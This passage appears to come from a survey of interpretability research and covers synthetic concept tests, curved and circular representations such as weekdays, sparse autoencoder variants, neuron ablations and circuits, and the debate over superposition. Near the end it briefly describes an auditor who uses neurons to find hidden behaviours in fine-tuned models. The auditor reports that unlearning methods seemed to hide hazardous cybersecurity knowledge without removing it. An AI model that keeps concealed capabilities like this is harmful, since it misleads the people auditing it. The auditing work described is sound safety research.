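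Researchers who want to know what a network does on ordinary inputs can guard against misleading results by swapping the whole layer as well as the chosen direction. If only the direction swap has an effect, that effect depends on a combination of activations that the network doesn't normally produce.

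## Tests with known structure: synthetic data and curved concepts

When a method misses a concept in a trained network, or finds something unexpected, researchers can't always tell whether the problem is the method, the labels or the network. To remove this doubt, they can write a program that builds synthetic activation vectors from concepts with known strengths and directions, run the method on those vectors, and compare the concepts it finds with the known ones. Chanin and colleagues used this approach to show what causes absorption.

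In synthetic data, the researcher chooses the shape of the planted concepts and how they combine. Success shows only that a method works on activations with that structure, which a real model's activations may not have. A failure on simple synthetic data is more likely to carry over to real models, as long as their activations share the property that caused it.

### The regions an autoencoder can mark out

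The formula that computes a latent limits the shape of the region of activation space where the latent is active. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out this shape for three common kinds of sparse autoencoder. A ReLU latent is active in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. So is a JumpReLU latent, which differs only in setting small positive values to zero. In a Top-K autoencoder, doubling the activation vector doubles every score, so the same K latents still score highest. Each latent is therefore active in wedges that start at a central point and widen outwards. As a result, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, and Top-K autoencoders suit concepts that lie in different directions from the centre.

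Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the centre, at distances 1, 3 and 7. Any half-space that contains the middle concept also contains one of the others, so no single ReLU latent can isolate it. A Top-K latent does not distinguish between the three, because they differ only in distance.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE that can handle such cases. Each latent has a learned point **w**ᵢ, and the activations depend on the distance to that point:

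***z*** = sparsemax(−λ|**x** − **w**₁|², −λ|**x** − **w**₂|², …)

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input, and most of those numbers are usually zero. With learned points at 1, 3 and 7 and λ = 1, the middle latent is active only between about 1.8 and 5.1, so it isolates the middle concept.

The test of the theory used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but they never scored above 0.5 on one that no line could separate. A latent would score 0.5 if it were active on the whole concept and on two others that were equally common. Top-K latents had similar, rather low scores on both concepts, although the best captured the separable one well. SpaDE scored 1 on both but tended to divide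 one of the clusters in two.

A second test used five clusters, with between 6 and 126 dimensions each, in a 128-dimensional space. A Top-K autoencoder uses the same number of latents, *k*, for every input. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. The number SpaDE used matched the cluster's dimension almost exactly, but only at certain settings.

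SpaDE also did best on two trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents detected the parts of speech with an F1 score of 1. In DINOv2, an image model, they also scored 1 on four of ten classes of photograph. But in all these tests each input belongs to one concept, just as each word in the grammar has one part of speech. Most texts contain many concepts at once, which is a serious problem for SpaDE.

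### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts have an internal order that no single direction can represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is day 0, day *n* has the coordinates

(cos(2π*n*/7), sin(2π*n*/7)).

The last two columns of the table show two latents that an autoencoder might learn. Each projects the activations onto the direction of its own day, subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU.

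| Day | Angle | Coordinates | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.12 | 0 |

Each latent is active on an arc that extends 60 degrees to either side of its day, and seven such latents cover the circle. If the activations for a given day vary only slightly between texts, all the top examples of latent 1 mention Monday, so someone who reads them will label it "Monday", and likewise label the others "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and so on. The seven labels are correct, but they don't show that the model arranges the days in a cycle. The weaker activations do show this, since latent 1 is also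 slightly active on Sunday and Tuesday and on no other day. With a threshold of 0.3, latent 1 detects Monday perfectly but no longer shows which days are next to it.

The plane captures the weekly cycle and shifts along it, which a single direction can't do. Projecting onto (1, 0) gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Turning that direction by 10 degrees gives every day a different score, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Moving two days later is a rotation in the plane, so no single steering vector works for every starting day. Moving from Monday to Wednesday means adding (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Saturday to Monday means adding (1.22, 0.97).

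The difference in means can also fail to detect that a text mentions any weekday. If texts without a weekday lie at the centre of the circle, the difference is zero, because the seven days average to (0, 0). This is less of a problem in real activations, where Engels and colleagues found another direction that shows how strongly the concept is present, which makes the overall shape more like a cone than a circle.

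An autoencoder could represent the circle with fewer latents, but several of them would then have to be active on the same day. The sparsity penalty therefore favors many latents, each for a small part of the circle. Engels and colleagues used this splitting to search for circles without labels. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shape. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B for days and months. They also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how poorly each shape breaks down into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, so the search doesn't show how common such concepts are.

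The researchers tested whether models use the circle by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the new day's vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about what guessing would give, so a clear geometric pattern doesn't guarantee that a model can compute with it.

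### Between Monday and Tuesday

If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, the points between two days might also have a meaning, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in three language models and concluded that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

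They saw the same small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the largest was 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations along the circle, halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activations the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

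Sentences that express uncertainty about the day don't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and others had seen a smoother change, but they had steered close to the output, where fewer layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand why activations have these stable regions, and that a concept with only seven values may be a poor guide to continuous ones such as colour.

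If the days are separate states, "Monday" is a fair description of a latent that is active on one part of the circle, though it omits which days are next to Monday. More is lost with a continuous concept, because any boundary between one latent's part and the next is arbitrary.

### Planted spheres, donuts and Möbius strips

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how autoencoders divide up such concepts. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface, that may bend through a larger space. They placed 48 manifolds of eight kinds in a 128-dimensional space: circles, spheres, donuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They made each activation vector by adding together one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained Top-K autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active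 at once.

A shape's own dimension differs from the number of directions needed to contain it. A circle has one dimension, since a single angle gives the position on it, but it takes two directions to contain it. The planted donuts have two dimensions and take four directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore selected about as many latents as a shape has directions, and measured how much of the shape's variance those latents could reconstruct. The autoencoders represented shapes in three ways:

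| Name | Which latents are active on the shape |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | Different latents on different parts, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many latents with partly overlapping ranges |

As the number of active latents rose, the autoencoders went from shattering to capture to dilution, with the best capture at about four. But four shapes of average size need ten or eleven directions, so even this autoencoder could not have completely captured all the shapes in an input. The planted data may also have been less crowded than a language model's activations, because the 48 shapes together need only about 126 of the 128 available directions.

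The researchers then looked at concepts such as temperature, colour and age in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. With five kinds of autoencoder, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape spans. Real autoencoders therefore seem to dilute these concepts. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active for years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade. Goodfire, the company behind the work, describes a temperature example in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the scale, and another, for extreme heat, is active at the other. The top examples for either latent would suggest a concept about weather, without showing that the two latents cover parts of one scale.

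Different autoencoders divided the same shape into different latents, but each autoencoder's latents together described the shape in much the same way. This may be one reason why retrained autoencoders can have unstable latents but reproducible subspaces.

To put the pieces back together, researchers need to know which latents belong to the same shape. Similarity of direction is an unreliable guide. In the weekday example, the Monday and Thursday latents point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the pattern of which latents are active together. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if not. They fitted the model

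*P*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ allows for how often a latent is active, and *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other. Large values of either sign suggest that the latents belong to the same shape. In Llama, this separated latents for colours, days and temperature better than similarity of direction did, though the comparison used only three latents for each concept. It also turned up a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts that nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the procedure as a workaround, since it depends on how well the autoencoder has divided up the shape to begin with.

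### Mixtures of local regions

Another option is to give up directions that apply everywhere and describe activation space as a collection of regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that needs no labels. Each region *k* has a centre **μ**ₖ and a few directions of its own, the columns of **W**ₖ. An activation vector in that region is approximately

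**x** ≈ **μ**ₖ + **W**ₖ**z**,

where **z** gives the position within the region. For each vector, the model computes the probability that it came from each region, and these probabilities add up to 1.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten directions in each region. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others covered a single word. In a region for the word "National", the directions separated sports leagues from historic registers and political committees. Related regions were often close together, so a broad concept such as emotion could span several regions.

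The main validation used the causal tests of *MIB*, described in the previous section. The mixtures scored 4 to 15 points higher than SAE latents on all eight combinations of model and variable. They also beat a mask over the original coordinates on five of the eight and distributed alignment search on two. The comparison with latents isn't entirely fair, because the researchers trained the mixtures, but not the autoencoders, on the benchmark's training texts. For a city's continent, country and language in Gemma, the centres of the regions were enough. For the position of an answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres cut the score from 80 to 39, so the local directions mattered too.

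In most settings, moving an activation vector towards a region's centre also steered the model better than adding a latent's direction or a difference in means. Prompting and ReFT-r1's learned directions steered it better still. These tests didn't compare how well a region and the best single direction detect a labelled concept.

The method has a clear weakness on planted data because it treats each activation vector as coming from one region. Suppose "Monday" adds (1, 0, 0, 0) to the activations and "March" adds (0, 0, 1, 0). A text that mentions both has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0). If one region is centred on "Monday" and another on "March", the closest weighted average of the two centres is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), because the weights must add up to 1. The alternative is a separate region for each pair of day and month, which takes 84 regions instead of 19.

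SpaDE has the same limitation because its activations also add up to 1. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if its learned points cover the sums of two shapes well, they can't also lie close to either shape alone. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations and a mixture of regions about 55%, compared with at least 84% for ordinary autoencoders. SpaDE's perfect scores on separate clusters therefore don't carry over to activations that combine many concepts.

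### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the idea of adding concepts together but give each one several directions. Their block-sparse featurizers are autoencoders whose directions come in blocks of *b*. The contribution of block *g* is

*z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*_b**d**_b,

and one common version keeps only the *k* blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length, √(*z*₁² + … + *z*_b²). The coordinates can be negative, so two directions are enough to cover a whole plane. ReLU latents along the same two directions would cover only a quarter of it.

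The length of a block shows whether the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which form it takes. For the weekdays, a block with two directions has length 1 on every day and 0 at the centre of the circle, so a single threshold on the length detects any mention of a weekday, and the angle identifies which day it is.

Fel and colleagues built each synthetic input by adding together several shapes, such as circles, spheres and donuts. They then measured how much of each shape's variance the matching block or latents recovered. SMixAE is another recent method that uses groups of directions. The last column shows the effect of changing two of the methods to be more like the researchers' own method.

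| Method | Share of variance recovered | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Top-K autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of local regions | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The best possible score was 0.99. The modified mixture added the regions' contributions instead of averaging them, which supports the explanation of why the original mixture fails on sums. Fel, Kowal and Byun also report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that a single block of size *b* recovered the shapes better than the autoencoder did, even when the autoencoder could use its best *b* latents. However, high scores were to be expected because the planted data have exactly the structure that block-sparse featurizers assume.

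A test on curve detectors doesn't depend on that assumption. InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, has neurons that are active on curves, each over a limited range of angles. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between these ranges, but each latent also covers only a limited range. When Fel and colleagues drew curves at every angle, a single block was active on all of them, and the position within the block changed with the angle. Part of that position went round twice for each full turn of the curve, which explains why some of the neurons are active both on a curve and on the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

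They also compared blocks with single latents on known concepts in DINOv3, a newer image model. For each ImageNet class, they picked the one block or latent that best detected it. Blocks had higher F1 scores on average at every sparsity level they tried, and the advantage grew with block size. They also rendered 12 objects with the sun in different positions and looked for blocks that varied with the lighting. The length of one block closely followed the amount of light on the scene for every object. They chose this block using the same images, so some agreement was expected, but a block that depended on the objects' shapes would not have followed the light on all 12.

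Blocks in DINOv3 typically used two to four dimensions, even when they had 16 available. If the same is true of most vision models, a single direction will usually miss some of the variation within a concept. A single direction may still be enough to detect the concept. These tests don't settle that, because they compared blocks with latents learned without labels. Nobody has yet shown that a block detects an ImageNet class better than a difference in means or a linear probe would. The evidence also comes only from images, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language would match its structure poorly.

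## Ablation tests: how much of a neuron's effect lies in its strongest activations

A high threshold leaves out most of a unit's activations, but this matters less if the rest of the network hardly uses them. Researchers can check whether it does by setting the weak activations to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. The tests below are on neurons in the MLP blocks of language models, where the unit axes are special. Many of the earlier results on language models used coordinates of the residual stream, which has no special axes.

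### Gated neurons

Most recent language models use gated neurons instead of ReLU neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector **x** and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

*a* = SiLU(**w**_gate · **x**) × (**w**_in · **x**), where SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed output vector, **w**_out, to the residual stream. When *z* is large and positive, SiLU(*z*) is close to *z*, and the gate is "open". When *z* is negative, SiLU(*z*) is between −0.28 and 0, and the gate is nearly closed.

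| Gate sum | In sum | SiLU of gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | −0.07 | 0.2 |

The first two activations are equally strong, but they push the residual stream in opposite directions. A list of the examples with the highest activations would include only the first. In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that the four sign combinations can have quite different functions, so understanding a neuron's positive activations is not enough.

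Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in a text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its positive activations are likely to be weak. Someone who sorted texts by positive activation would read texts on which the neuron does very little. An automatically generated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

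A gated neuron also reads two directions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) examined 12 language models and found many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, which it calls "double checking". The activation is strong only if the product of the input's scores along the two directions is large, so no projection onto a single direction reproduces it exactly.

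### Removing the weakest activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model depends on its weak activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and a separate shared expert processes every token. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of these activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error on text, rose by only 2.9%.

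In a test of single neurons across many tokens, most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

The ablation ranks different neurons' activations on a single token, while the percentiles rank one neuron's activations across tokens, as a list of top examples does. The scale of a gated neuron's activations is partly arbitrary, as it is for a ReLU neuron, and this matters more when comparing different neurons. The ablation may therefore have removed some neurons with sizeable effects, and fewer than 320 might be enough if neurons were ranked by effect.

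The percentile result supports studying strong activations of both signs, but these cover a much wider range than the usual top examples. In a million tokens, about 60,000 of a neuron's activations lie beyond the two cut-offs. A researcher who reads the top 20 sees a tiny and possibly unusual fraction of them. Even Network Dissection's threshold, which keeps the highest 0.5%, would leave out most of them.

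An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. If ablation raised the loss by 29% on one token in ten and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by about 2.9%, provided the tokens started with similar losses. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* suggests that this is a realistic concern. A pre-activation is the value that goes into a neuron's nonlinear function, and in functions like SiLU a negative one gives only a weak output. When the researchers set only the negative pre-activations of a small, selected group of neurons to zero, the model became much worse at grammar. As a control, they did the same to many more neurons outside the group, enough to raise the overall prediction error by a similar amount. Grammar stayed largely intact, while scores on tests unrelated to grammar fell further than in the first case, so the weak activations of the selected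 neurons matter particularly for grammar.

### The share of neurons and the number of neurons

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The table covers the dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token.

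| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lower share is nearly three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

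Part of the difference comes from what they counted. With the shared expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Expert neurons tend to activate most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but the router sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

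The figures matter most for explaining everything a model computes on a token, since 286,000 activations are far too many to read. They don't show whether any one of those neurons has a clear role.

### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and how later ones used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons were still polysemantic when measured this way.

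This standard is easier to meet than one based on the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. The findings therefore don't directly contradict earlier studies in which people saw no common theme in a neuron's top examples.

Tigges and colleagues next had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. Another model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

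Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains anything close to the concept. Suppose a neuron is active only on passages about Colorado, but its description is "US states". If 2% of random passages mention a state, a judge who follows the description will be right on every Colorado passage and on 98% of the random ones. On passages about Utah or Texas, the judge would be wrong every time. *AxBench* included hard negatives for this reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing a finding against explicit, meaningful alternatives. For this neuron, the alternative description would be "Colorado", and passages about other states would distinguish it from "US states".

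Precision can also be low despite a score of 95% if the neuron is rarely active. If one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't, fewer than 2% of the passages the judge selects would activate it.

Tigges and colleagues ran a stricter test by replacing a neuron's strong activations with values that a model predicted token by token from the description. A description that is too broad should do badly because it predicts activations in the wrong places. The replacements undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such texts confirm that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but they can't show what else does.

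*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous critique of the Goodfire work, argues that the choice of texts matters for another reason. One purpose of studying a model's neurons is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary documents may not be enough. The critique calls for tests on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also suggests checking whether the description predicts the model's behaviour any better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt.

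### Small circuits of neurons

A different kind of ablation test looks for the neurons behind one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference as *m*, the difference between the two words' logits, and looked for a small set of units, called a circuit, that produces it.

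To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

(*m*_circuit − *m*_none)/(*m*_full − *m*_none),

where *m*_full is the normal difference and *m*_none is the difference with all the units ablated. If these are 5 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They then ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to zero. Without this second test, a circuit could score well even if other neurons duplicated its work.

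Arora and colleagues chose units by their estimated effect on the output, not by their peak activation. For each unit, they multiplied the change in activation between "The parents" and "The parent" by the gradient of *m*, which estimates how much a small change in the unit would affect the model's preference. With about 200 neurons, the circuits were nearly perfect on both tests and as small as circuits made from SAE latents.

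Earlier comparisons favoured latents over neurons for two reasons. First, they represented neurons by the MLP block's output, after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller, probably because the nonlinear function gives those activations special axes. Second, they used a noisier way of estimating gradients. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values while computing the gradient. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them using only the original sentence, without the matching one.

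The figure of 200 neurons is compatible with inneratom-ai's much larger numbers. Arora and colleagues wanted to preserve one preference in simple template sentences, whereas inneratom-ai needed to preserve the model's predictions of every word in ordinary text.

They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Thirteen of the 23 have a minus sign in the published list, which marks the negative side of a neuron's activation. A search limited to positive peaks would have missed those 13.

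The researchers sorted these neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor chosen for that group. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's first choice of word, but scaling the "state" group did not. On most of the 50 questions in the data set, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit are harder to explain, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

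### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, studied what neurons do as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so its output can be consistent even when its inputs are not. For example, the "John" neuron has a single function if we judge it by its output, although it is polysemantic if we judge it by the texts that activate it, which cover subjects as unrelated as password crackers and the Gospels.

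They read the output vectors with the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to estimate which words a vector in a middle layer will eventually promote. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens works. The J-lens averages over text positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the result. Their improved version gives those positions less weight and filters out spurious words. The figure measures what a neuron adds on one occasion, so it doesn't measure how many neurons share a concept.

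Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. The fact is therefore distributed across neurons, even though a researcher can interpret the individual neurons.

A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a concept using their top-activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readouts, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. As steering vectors, the neurons' output vectors did about as well as trained methods.

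The comparison with classifiers changes both the axes and the use of labels, so we can't tell from it how much of the classifiers' advantage comes from combining units. In *AxBench*, most of the gap between latents and directions came from choosing the latents by their descriptions instead of labelled examples. Choosing each neuron partly by its output probably helped with steering, since Arad and colleagues found that this helps with latents.

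An auditor also used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this to models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

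In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition in neurons. Cammarata, who also worked on the Goodfire study, offers this as a working hypothesis.

Part of the case comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier where researchers first described many polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. They did not have more neurons that mixed unrelated concepts, which would be expected if a shortage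 of neurons forced networks to combine them.

Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a car detector appeared to be spread across several dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from that combination, and he found none that did.

He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but the neuron's final examples look unrelated.

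Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and about 1.7% of neurons in the OpenAI project were interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the neurons themselves.

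The estimate also depends on the lowest activation counted. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata argues that including weak activations mostly adds related topics like these, but agrees that the percentage varies with the threshold. *LLMs are not already clean* describes a planned labelling study to check the 90% figure.

A 2022 experiment gives a reason to be careful with evidence from strong activations. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, changed the activation function of a language model's neurons. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what the neuron represented rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss in the model's performance. But the researchers found signs that the model still represented other concepts with small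 activations, which a later step scaled up again. A design change can therefore make neurons easier to interpret near their peaks while moving other information to their weaker activations. Cammarata's improved networks may not do this, but studying only their neurons' strongest activations could not rule it out.

Like some other researchers, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features depending on the context. They also describe a problem that would remain even if every unit had one clear meaning. Units pass information through the residual stream, where directions overlap, so two units that never work together can appear strongly connected in the weights. Interpreting each neuron correctly would therefore not be enough to determine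 what the network computes.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved, and that compression is needed more in the residual stream. She also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into separate components, in which the MLP blocks had fewer active components than neurons. If she is right, clear neurons are no evidence against overlapping directions in the residual stream, where most probes and many SAEs operate.

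Nearly every neuron could have a clear role without every concept having its own neuron. Three neurons make up the "say Austin" group in Arora and colleagues' circuit, and one of them is described as "words ending in 'un'". That neuron may well have a single, easily described role, but no one would guess Austin from its top examples, and a threshold on its activation would select many texts unrelated to the city. Someone looking for the concept of Austin may therefore need to combine several neurons.
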